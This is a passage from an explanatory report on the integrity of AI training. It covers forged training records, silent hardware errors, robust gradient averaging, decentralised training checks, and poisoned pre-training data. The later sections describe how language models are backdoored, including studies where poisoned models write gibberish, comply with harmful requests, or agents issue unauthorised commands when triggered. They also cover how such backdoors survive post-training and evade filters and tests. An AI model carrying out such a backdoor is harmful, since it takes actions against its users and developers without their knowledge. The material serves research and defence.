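where f is the share of segments that are false and q is the number that the verifier picks at random. With 5% false, ten checks miss them 60% of the time and 60 checks miss them 5% of the time. With one false segment in 1,000, ten checks miss it 99% of the time. Looking at the largest updates may work better here, because a crude replacement would show up as a jump. But a hash recorded at the moment of saving catches any later swap at almost no cost, so a developer should compare hashes first and keep retraining for stretches that look suspicious.

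### Repairs to the method

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, later tried to leave forgers less freedom. They make the prover commit to the random seed before training, so that nobody can choose a convenient one afterwards. They also check which data the model has just seen, since a model briefly fits recent examples better than others. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data listed just before it, the record is probably false. Their procedures caught every forgery published up to then, which is encouraging, but they may still miss new kinds of forgery, just as Jia and colleagues' method handled only the attacks they had thought of.

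Removing the tolerance would be more thorough. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh have the trainer compute at higher precision than needed, round the results, and record the rounding decisions that could have gone either way. An auditor with a different type of GPU follows the same decisions and gets exactly the same weights, so even a tiny discrepancy counts as evidence. This worked for models of up to 117 million parameters. The auditor has to repeat all of the training, but if the results differ, the two sides can compare hashes to find where they first disagree.

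Cryptography offers the strongest guarantee. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer can convince anyone that each step followed the rules without revealing the data or the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof that takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasted. Producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters and only 16 images per batch. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

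## Wrong results during the computation

Proving every training step cryptographically is far too slow for a large run, so developers have to rely on their chips to calculate correctly. Some chips return wrong results without reporting an error, a problem known as silent data corruption. Few cases of deliberate interference with the arithmetic are public, so these accidental faults are the best evidence of what wrong results do to a model.

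### How often chips miscalculate

Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six interruptions of Llama 3's 54-day run to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated such corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Both figures are a few years old, and Meta's includes only errors that stopped the job.

ByteDance has since looked for the errors that don't stop a job. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checked the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. At this rate, 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. Thirteen of the 18 incidents came in the first half of the period, before engineers had removed most of the faulty GPUs.

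Many chips become faulty after they are deployed, so testing new ones doesn't solve the problem. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught a quarter of the faults, while 40% appeared only after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that prolonged heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

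The faults are also erratic. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run went wrong. In another case at ByteDance, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of them, at varying steps, whereas a software bug would usually cause the spike at the same step each time.

### One flipped bit

Most language models now train largely in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size), and seven hold the fraction. The effect of an error depends mostly on which bit it changes:

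| Bit that flips in the number 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.5039 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In April 2026, Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications, which take up most of the training time. They trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on a single GPU. In tests of 1,000 steps with the smallest model, errors in the sign or fraction had no noticeable effect on the loss, while errors in the exponent raised the loss or produced "not a number" values.

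### In the forward pass

A wrong value in the forward pass distorts the model's predictions for one batch, and therefore the loss and the gradient. The weights are still correct at that point, and the next step recomputes all intermediate values. Accordingly, Altenbernd and colleagues saw small spikes in the loss that disappeared immediately.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that some errors last longer. They tested two language models, with 124 and 135 million parameters. In 1% of the training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in one part of the model. They measured the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end, and compared each with the normal variation between fault-free runs.

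Errors in the parts of the model that process the content of the text caused the largest increases in loss, but later training mostly reversed these increases. The "queries" and "keys" are numbers that determine how much weight the model gives each earlier word. Errors in them barely changed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end.

The model converts its attention scores into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so an absurdly large score becomes a share close to 1. That share passes any later check, but the model learns from the wrong words in that step. Xia and colleagues saw the same pattern when they corrupted only one step in 1,000.

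### In the gradient

Errors in the backward pass are more dangerous because they go straight into the update. In tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, the gradient norm (the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries) was normally about 2. Faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.

Most large runs limit such jumps by gradient clipping. If the norm ‖g‖ exceeds a limit τ, the software shrinks the whole gradient:

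clipped g = g × τ/‖g‖

With τ = 1, clipping halves a gradient with norm 2. If one wrong value raises the norm to a million, clipping divides every value by a million. The update then has a normal length but consists almost entirely of the error.

If the norm is infinite, the factor τ/‖g‖ is zero and the whole gradient disappears. The optimizer then moves the weights using only its averages of earlier gradients. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that in a large run, an infinite value from one chip could thus waste the work that thousands of other chips did in that step, though they did not test this.

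A "not a number" value is worse. Averaging passes it to every copy of the model, and once it reaches a weight, no later gradient can repair it, because adding an ordinary number to it still gives "not a number". The team then has to roll the model back.

### In the optimizer state

Adam's two averages keep an error in circulation after its batch has gone. Take a weight whose gradient is always 1, so that m and v are both 1 and each update has a size of η. Altenbernd and colleagues used common settings, under which each new gradient contributes 10% to m and its square contributes 0.1% to v. If one faulty gradient of 100 arrives without clipping, then

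m = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

v = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 11

and the update is 10.9/√11, or about 3.3 times its normal size. The average m forgets the error within a few dozen steps, but v takes thousands. After 50 correct gradients, the weight therefore moves only about a third as far per step as it should, and after 1,000 still less than half as far. A single error first pushes the weight too far and then slows its recovery.

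In an extreme case, v becomes infinite. Dividing by it makes every later update zero, so the weight never changes again. This happened by accident in one of the experiments with clipping switched off, and training stalled completely although the chips kept working.

With clipping on, the damage depended on how often the fault struck. After 1,000 steps, the 60-million-parameter model had these losses:

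| Share of steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Longer runs of 10,000 steps had a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting up to five steps. The largest model ended with a loss of 3.34 instead of 3.26. Across the three sizes, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Altenbernd and colleagues chose harmful bits and a high rate of faults, so these results show how bad the damage can be but are weak evidence of what is typical.

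### What remains in the weights

In a February 2025 study of real defects, Ma and colleagues paired 15 machines that had failed a cloud operator's tests with healthy ones. The software made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from a fault.

The worst machine got 2.9% of the values in one part of the forward pass wrong on average, while three others made no errors in that test. To measure the effect on a single update, Ma and colleagues copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the true gradient's length, even on the worst machine.

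Once the copying stopped, errors could build up in the weights. One faulty machine matched its partner exactly for 450 steps and then diverged quickly. Most pairs diverged at similar speeds, although some machines made far more errors than others. Apparently an error only has to start the divergence, and training then amplifies it.

Faulty machines can change a model without making it worse. Most models that the team fine-tuned on faulty machines answered questions as well as models fine-tuned on healthy machines. Their answers differed no more than if the team had shuffled the training data differently.

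The one drastic exception occurred on a reading-comprehension task, where the loss spiked on several machines during fine-tuning. Training recovered when the spike came midway, but on one machine it came near the end, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the healthy one. The timing of an error can therefore matter as much as its size, because enough correct steps afterward repair much of the damage.

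These models trained entirely on one faulty machine, while in a large run one machine's errors mix with correct results from thousands of others. On the other hand, the models were fairly small and the pre-training runs were short. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, links the damage to how stable the training is and reports "not a number" values when training larger models.

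### Noticing an error during training

Watching the loss and the gradient norm adds the least overhead of any defence, and most teams already do it, but it catches little. Xia and colleagues tested several defences on a model with about 1 billion parameters. When they corrupted ten values at a time, the final loss was 0.017 too high both without any defence and with software that looked for spikes in the loss. Monitoring helped more against heavy faults, which made the unprotected run break down completely, but the final loss was still 0.115 too high.

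Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of Adam's updates. If it jumps, the software repeats the step before changing the weights. A faulty chip will probably not make the same mistake twice, so the repetition both confirms the error and removes it. This returned the loss to its fault-free level in all three model sizes and added about 1% to the running time. But the researchers switched off their artificial faults during the repetition, and a chip that fails often could corrupt the repeated step too.

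Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of 11% to 12% for the same method. Part of the gap may come from their smaller batches. Checking the updates takes about as long for a small batch as for a large one, and each of their GPUs processed only eight sequences per step, compared with 512 in the original tests.

Their own system, TrainSDC, computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it looks for signals that grow or shrink unusually on one GPU compared with the others. To protect the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ (32,768), which makes every gradient larger. Gradients are usually tiny, so the high bits of their exponents are often 0, and a flip to 1 makes the number enormous. The scaling turns many of those bits into 1, so a flip shrinks the number instead, which does little harm. The software divides the gradients by 32,768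 before the update.

With TrainSDC, the final loss was within 0.001 of the fault-free run for both light and heavy faults, with an overhead of 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another. The system detected about 42% of the forward-pass faults with ten wrong values and 82% of those with 100,000, but the faults it missed evidently did little damage. Nobody has yet tested it on real faulty chips.

### Doing the work twice

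Doing every calculation twice and comparing the results would expose almost any hardware error, but it would roughly double the computation. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare copy of the model, which repeats the work of a different group of chips at each step. With 100 groups, this needs only 1% more chips. A group that produces an error at every step would be caught within 100 steps, but one that produces an error once in 1,000 steps would take 100,000 steps on average to catch.

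To save memory, many training runs discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues use this recomputation to check for errors. AEGIS also uses it, storing a short fingerprint of the first result and comparing it with the second. This check exposed 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance.

The other six came from checksums and related warnings. A checksum tests a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a chip has to multiply two small tables of numbers:

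| A | B | Correct product | Row sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 | 41 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 | 93 |

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which must equal the row sums of the product. If the chip returns 23 instead of 22, the first row adds up to 42 instead of 41, which reveals the error. For large tables, this check takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication.

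Rounding makes checksums harder to use, because ordinary bfloat16 results already differ slightly from the expected sums. Ma and colleagues could not make checksums work reliably. Lei and colleagues succeeded by using the more precise totals that the chip keeps before rounding. With checksums of the rounded results, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected equally well.

AEGIS checked only a sample of the multiplications, so it slowed training by just 0.86%. Other tests at ByteDance later found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover. Other faulty GPUs may have gone undetected.

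### Finding the faulty chip

Every hardware incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed was reproducible on the same GPU, sometimes days later. Engineers therefore have to find and remove the faulty chip, not just correct the affected step.

Standard tests are poor at finding machines that produce wrong results. In a comparison on eight machines with known faults, AEGIS found all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic program took hours and found two. The comparison is somewhat biased against the program, since these machines had passed such tests before they entered the cluster. But Zheng and colleagues also report that artificial stress tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance. Some chips fail only in certain operations or with numbers in a certain range, so a test has to run the actual workload to catch them.

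After an alarm, the SDCHunter system divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data from the last checkpoint, and compares hashes of what they compute. Once it has found the group of machines where the results differ, training can resume without that group while engineers look for the faulty chip. The system has dealt with 40 incidents. It needs training software that gives exactly repeatable results, and this requirement slowed ByteDance's runs by less than 0.01%.

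More detailed checks during the search can make errors harder to find. Comparing results only where GPUs exchange data slowed the replay by 4.3%, while checking after every operation made it almost eight times slower. The extra checks also changed the load on the chips, and some errors became rarer. Ma and colleagues saw the same effect.

| Defence | What it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss and gradient norm | Large errors | Almost nothing |
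| Repeating a step after an unusual update | Errors that distort the update | About 1%, or 11–12% in a rival team's test |
| TrainSDC | Errors in queries and keys, and many others | 1.65–6.76% |
| AEGIS | Most errors in the main operations, by sampling | 0.86% |
| Duplicating all the work | Almost all hardware errors | About double the computation |
| Manufacturer's diagnostics | 2 of 8 known faulty machines | Hours per GPU |

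A large developer should probably combine a low-overhead continuous check like AEGIS, which detects errors that leave the loss unchanged, with a replay system like SDCHunter, which locates the faulty chip.

### Induced memory errors

People can also cause hardware errors deliberately. In 2025, three researchers showed that one user of a shared graphics chip could change bits in another user's memory. Changing one bit in the exponent of one weight could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits that let the chip repair small errors. The researchers found that this slowed machine learning by up to 10%.

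They also warned that stronger attacks might defeat error correction, and this has since happened. The research-computing consortium OSG (2026) told its members in August 2026 about a newer attack that changes several bits at once and overwhelms error correction. Nvidia has updated its guidance.

The danger is greatest in cloud services where strangers share a GPU. A large training run normally has its GPUs to itself, so an attacker would first need access to the cluster. The copies of the model in such a run should also have identical weights after every update, so comparing hashes of the weights would reveal a change in one copy. This check would miss an error in a gradient, because averaging spreads the error to every copy.

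### Averaging with untrusted machines

Some projects train a model on computers that belong to many people. A participant may send a wrong gradient because of a fault, out of laziness or on purpose, and the project's organizers can't inspect the machine.

Suppose five workers report these gradients for one weight: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −96. Their mean is −92/5 = −18.4, which would move the weight in the wrong direction and more than 18 times too far. The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is 1.0, so the bad gradient has no visible effect.

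Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, proved that the weakness isn't specific to the plain mean. No linear combination of the gradients, however it weights the workers, can tolerate even one that sends arbitrary values. The proof is short. If the combination is

λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

and the last worker is dishonest, that worker can make the result equal any U by sending

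gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁)/λₙ

This works whenever λₙ is not zero. Giving a suspicious worker a small weight only means that it has to send a larger number.

Their alternative, Krum, chooses the gradient that lies closest to its neighbours. With n workers, of which at most f are bad, it works as follows:

1. For each gradient, find the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to them. The total is the gradient's score.
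3. Use the gradient with the lowest score for the update, and ignore the rest.

In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each gradient has two relevant neighbours:

| Gradient | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (both workers) | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| −96 | 9,389.61 and 9,409 | 18,798.61 |

Krum therefore uses 1.0. The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the total number of workers and f is the number of bad ones. Tolerating one bad worker therefore takes at least five workers, and tolerating ten takes at least 23.

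### Where robust rules fail

All such rules assume that most workers are honest and that honest gradients resemble each other. If most workers are bad, they can control the median. If four workers train on English text and one on Tamil, the Tamil gradient looks like an outlier, and a robust rule may discard it even when it carries what the model most needs to learn.

Honest gradients also vary by chance, and Krum's guarantee holds only if this variation is small compared with the true gradient. If all parameters are similarly noisy, the total variation grows with the square root of their number. For a billion parameters, it is about 32,000 times the variation in one parameter, so large models may not meet the condition. Krum also uses a single worker's gradient, which varies more than an average would. Averaging 100 honest gradients reduces random variation by a factor of ten.

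Later research found that errors small enough to pass as normal variation can still add up over many steps if they are all in the same direction. These errors are hard to detect by checking each step separately. Rules that use a running average of each worker's gradients work better, because random differences cancel out over time, making consistent errors easier to distinguish.

### Checks in decentralised training

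Recent projects mostly check the contributions directly. Prime Intellect, an American company, used outsiders' machines to help train *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. These machines only generated attempts at problems for reinforcement learning, and separate training machines computed the updates. Each outside machine also sent compact fingerprints of the model's internal values. A checker could reproduce these in one pass over the finished text, which is much faster than generating it, and reject work that came from a different or altered model. The project also assigned each machine its problems, so nobody could choose only easy ones.

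*Verde* (2025), a method from the company Gensyn, has several providers run the same training. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that one. The result is correct if at least one provider is honest. The method requires at least twice the computation of a single training run, and different kinds of GPU must produce exactly the same numbers.

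Templar, a project that pays participants in cryptocurrency, lets outsiders contribute to the model's updates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin et al., 2025) describes how a validator evaluates a contribution by measuring the model's loss before and after applying it, both on the participant's assigned data and on other data. Honest training should lower the loss, and lower it more on the assigned data. A participant who skipped the work or copied someone else's would not produce this difference.

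The approach has worked at a considerable scale. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with participation open to anyone. However, the test rewards a contribution for being useful on the sampled text, so an update could pass it and still teach the model something harmful that the sample doesn't cover. An update that an honest machine computes from bad data could pass in the same way.

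## Poisoned and deliberately altered training data

Flawed training data can teach a model something its developer does not want, even when every training step is computed correctly. Developers of language models take most of their pre-training text from the public web, where anyone can publish and there is too much text to read in full. Some people put harmful text there to attack a model. Others alter their own pictures or writing to keep companies from profiting from their work.

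Poisoning can aim to make a model worse in general or to teach it a backdoor while leaving its ordinary behaviour unchanged. A backdoor requires far less poisoned data, and much of the public alarm comes from assuming that a result about backdoors also holds for general damage.

### Making a model worse in general

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in a share ε (epsilon) of corrupted text. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 4.6 gives a perplexity of about 100, as if the model were guessing among 100 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

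Δ = C·εᵃ

where C and a are constants fitted to the results.

The measured exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. One would expect it to be 2, because poison moves the weights away from their best position by a distance roughly proportional to ε, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of that distance. A tenth of the poison should then do a hundredth of the damage.

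Halder and colleagues suspect that rare examples are the reason, because a model that learns from unusual text can't easily ignore unusual poison. They worked out the consequences in a simplified statistical model, where q measures how quickly extreme values become rare. The exponent is q/(q + 2) with limited data and 2 − 2/q with ample data. For q = 3, a tenth of the poison would still do a quarter of the damage with limited data, but only about a twentieth with ample data. It is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism operates in real language models.

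The damage depends on the poison's share of the data, whatever the exponent, so someone who wants to degrade a model needs more poison when the developer collects more clean text. *K2-Horizon*'s pre-training used 15.1 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents of 1,680 tokens each.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Backdoors, by contrast, require a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper, published in October 2025 by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pre-training. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on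 about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The models learned from the poisoned documents to write gibberish after a particular trigger. The team compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. An increase of 50 is enough to make the text visibly damaged. By the end of training, the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200 at every model size when 250 poisoned documents were used, but the backdoor did not work with 100.

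The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data was tiny, and much smaller for the largest model:

| Model | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text, yet the backdoor worked about as well. A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Each poisoned document moves the weights towards the backdoor, and clean documents do little to reverse this, however many there are. With general damage, by contrast, clean text keeps correcting the predictions that the poison spoils. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution of the poison.

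Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In a related test, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German in over 80% of triggered cases. The researchers poisoned only their own copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service.

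### Whether 250 documents can ruin any model

Some news reports soon made the result sound broader than it was. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* said that so little corrupted data "can disrupt models regardless of their size". Nolan (2025), writing for Fortune, more carefully described a hidden vulnerability that a specific phrase triggers.

The poisoned models wrote normal text without the trigger, so a user who never entered it would notice nothing. Souly and colleagues also put the language-switching backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its scores on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

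"Any model" also goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. 250 documents would make up 0.0000028% of *K2-Horizon*'s pre-training text, a share 58 times smaller than in the training data of the largest model tested. The trend suggests that 250 might still be enough, but the 13-billion-parameter models appear to be the largest that anyone has publicly reported poisoning in this way.

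Gibberish is also easy to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Later evidence supports this caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent issue an unauthorised command whenever it met a trigger. Even with 2,500 poisoned documents, an agent with 4 billion parameters issued the command on only 1.4% of the test prompts when given 32 attempts at each.

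### Whether poison survives later training

Few people use a model straight out of pre-training, so a backdoor matters mainly if it survives post-training. In an earlier study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless. Three of four planted effects survived:

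- writing gibberish after a trigger;
- repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger;
- preferring one product over another, or a false statement over a true one, without any trigger.

The fourth effect, complying with harmful requests, did not persist. Gibberish output persisted even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, which was a million tokens in these runs.

An appendix to the 2025 study contains some contrary evidence. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and about 100 such examples cut its success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But the new examples targeted almost exactly the behaviour the team had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't target it so closely.

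Hu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning would remove a backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data, using fine-tuning, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. When the trigger occurred naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string in material that the agent read, the figure after reinforcement learning was 10.5%.

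Counting 32 attempts as one makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If each attempt succeeded 8% of the time, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.92³², or 93%. But an agent that works all day makes many attempts, and one harmful command may be enough to do damage.

| Planted behaviour | Poison in pre-training | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% | Persisted |
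| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.1% | Disappeared |
| Unauthorised command, natural trigger | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts, in 32 attempts |
| Unauthorised command, rare trigger | 0.1% | 10.5% of prompts, in 32 attempts |
| Unauthorised command, rare trigger | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 attempts |

The last row comes from a single run, and the results at the lowest shares were noisy. A share of 0.01% produced a success rate of 0.8%, lower than the rate for a share 20 times smaller.

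It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, success with the natural trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters that were given a bias towards one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while larger ones kept less than 15%. Both trends come from small models, so neither reliably predicts how vulnerable a leading model would be.

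Poison can also enter the data used for post-training, including people's judgements of which answer is better. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes a 2024 attack called RankPoison, in which a dishonest annotator reversed some of these judgements and made a model write unusually long answers after a trigger. It also cites *PoisonBench*, a 2024 comparison of many models, in which even small amounts of poisoned preference data changed behaviour. Developers usually check such data more closely than web text, though those whose products train on users' live reactions, like Cursor's Composer, have less time to do so.

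In their own experiment, Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on ordinary instructions plus some toxic answers to prompts in African American Vernacular English. With 1% of the data poisoned, the smaller model became markedly more toxic in response to prompts in that dialect. Its answers to standard English changed comparatively little, so a test of average behaviour could easily miss the harm.

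### Filtering and removing duplicates

Before training, developers extract the text from web pages and discard most of it. Graf and colleagues measured how much injected text gets through these steps. They simulated the injection on stored copies of pages, so no poison reached the public web.

| Step | Share that passes | Left of 100 injected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from the page | 71.9% | 72 |
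| Rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 21 |
| Checking that the text is English | 40.4% | 8 |
| Scoring the text's quality | 47.1% | 4 |
| Removing duplicates | No effect | 4 |

These steps stopped 96% of the injected texts, so an attacker would need about 25 times as many to achieve the same effect. But the filters barely distinguish poisoned text from harmless text in the same position. After extraction, 5.5% of the poisoned text passed the remaining steps, compared with 7.2% of the harmless text.

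Removing duplicates helps only when poisoned documents resemble each other. If someone published 250 identical copies, deduplication would leave one, and even 100 were too few to work in the tests by Souly and colleagues. Deduplication made no difference to the texts Graf and colleagues injected, evidently because those texts varied enough.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the planted false claims. This is unsurprising, since a good rewrite preserves the text's meaning. Rewriting also requires a model to process every document, which takes much more computation than applying simple rules.

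A filter for poisoned documents could wrongly reject many harmless ones without much loss to the developer. Suppose it catches 90% of poisoned documents and rejects 0.5% of harmless ones. From a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would discard about five million harmless ones and leave 25 poisoned ones. But if an attacker had placed 2,500, it would leave 250. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for biological threats required less than 1% as much computation as training, but it looked for a known subject, while poisoned documents can be about anything.

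### Provenance

Provenance is a record of where each document came from and whether anyone has changed it. The US agencies recommend signing datasets, which makes later changes detectable but not poison that was already in the data when the developer collected it.

A developer could go further and accept only sources it trusts, but it would lose nearly all its documents if that ruled out Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection. Hu and colleagues suggest a milder approach that gives trusted sources more weight and anonymous web text less. None of these researchers measured how well this works against poisoned data.

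Good records also let the developer remove all of a source's documents if it turns out to be bad, and consider a rollback. When 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through a run, the first appears within the first half a per cent, so a clean checkpoint probably doesn't exist. But a checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have been trained on only about 100 of them, too few for the attack to work in the experiments. Resuming from that checkpoint with cleaned data might save part of the run, though nobody has shown that this works.

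### Testing for backdoors

Ordinary tests of a finished model reveal little about whether its training data was poisoned. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with 4-billion-parameter models, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pre-training, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On computer tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the planted command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

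Trying every possible trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 one-token triggers but 10¹⁵ three-token triggers. At a million tests a second, testing all the three-token triggers would take almost 32 years. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts, such as flagging improbable strings in the input, reconstructing likely triggers, or searching for suspicious patterns inside the model. Souly and colleagues note that flagging improbable strings causes false alarms, because real text contains many of them. This method also misses triggers that look ordinary. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof about undetectable backdoors further limits what testing can guarantee.

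Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, using several different proportions of poisoned data. Because the developers would know the triggers, they could measure whether the backdoors survived and whether their detectors found them. This seems worth doing because experiments on small models leave those questions open.

For agents, checking actions may be more practical than searching for triggers. Whatever triggers a backdoor, the agent still has to issue a command, and other software can block that command or ask a person first. Hu and colleagues recommend such checks, along with restricted permissions and isolated environments, but tested none of these measures. The checks would not stop a model from giving biased advice.

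Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. That holds if the defender keeps inspecting them, but defenders have little reason to do so when they don't suspect a backdoor.

### Unlearnable examples

Owners who alter their own data often have a more modest aim, which is to make it useless for training. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, did this for pictures by adding faint noise. If xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label and δᵢ (delta) the noise, they solve

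min over w, min over δᵢ: average loss of the model w on (xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

subject to a limit on the size of δᵢ, such as 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The procedure alternates between two kinds of step. It trains a model w on the altered pictures, then adjusts the noise so that the model's loss on them falls further.

Lowering the loss protects a picture because training changes a model's weights in response to errors. If the noise raises the model's probability for the right answer from 0.1 to 0.99, the size of the loss's slope falls from 0.9 to 0.01, so the picture changes the weights far less. The model learns to recognise the noise instead, which is useless on new pictures without it.

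In tests with small image classifiers, a standard network that normally reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only about 20% when all its training pictures carried the noise. When some of the pictures were clean, the model learned from those almost as well as if the altered ones had not been there. An owner can therefore use the noise to keep a model from learning from their own pictures, but not to spoil a developer's model that also trains on clean ones.

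The protection is also fragile. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) tested 12 methods of this kind and found that simple image compression restored accuracy to about 82% on average. These experiments used classifiers trained on small images, so they are weak evidence about the large models that generate images and text.

### Glaze, Nightshade and LightShed
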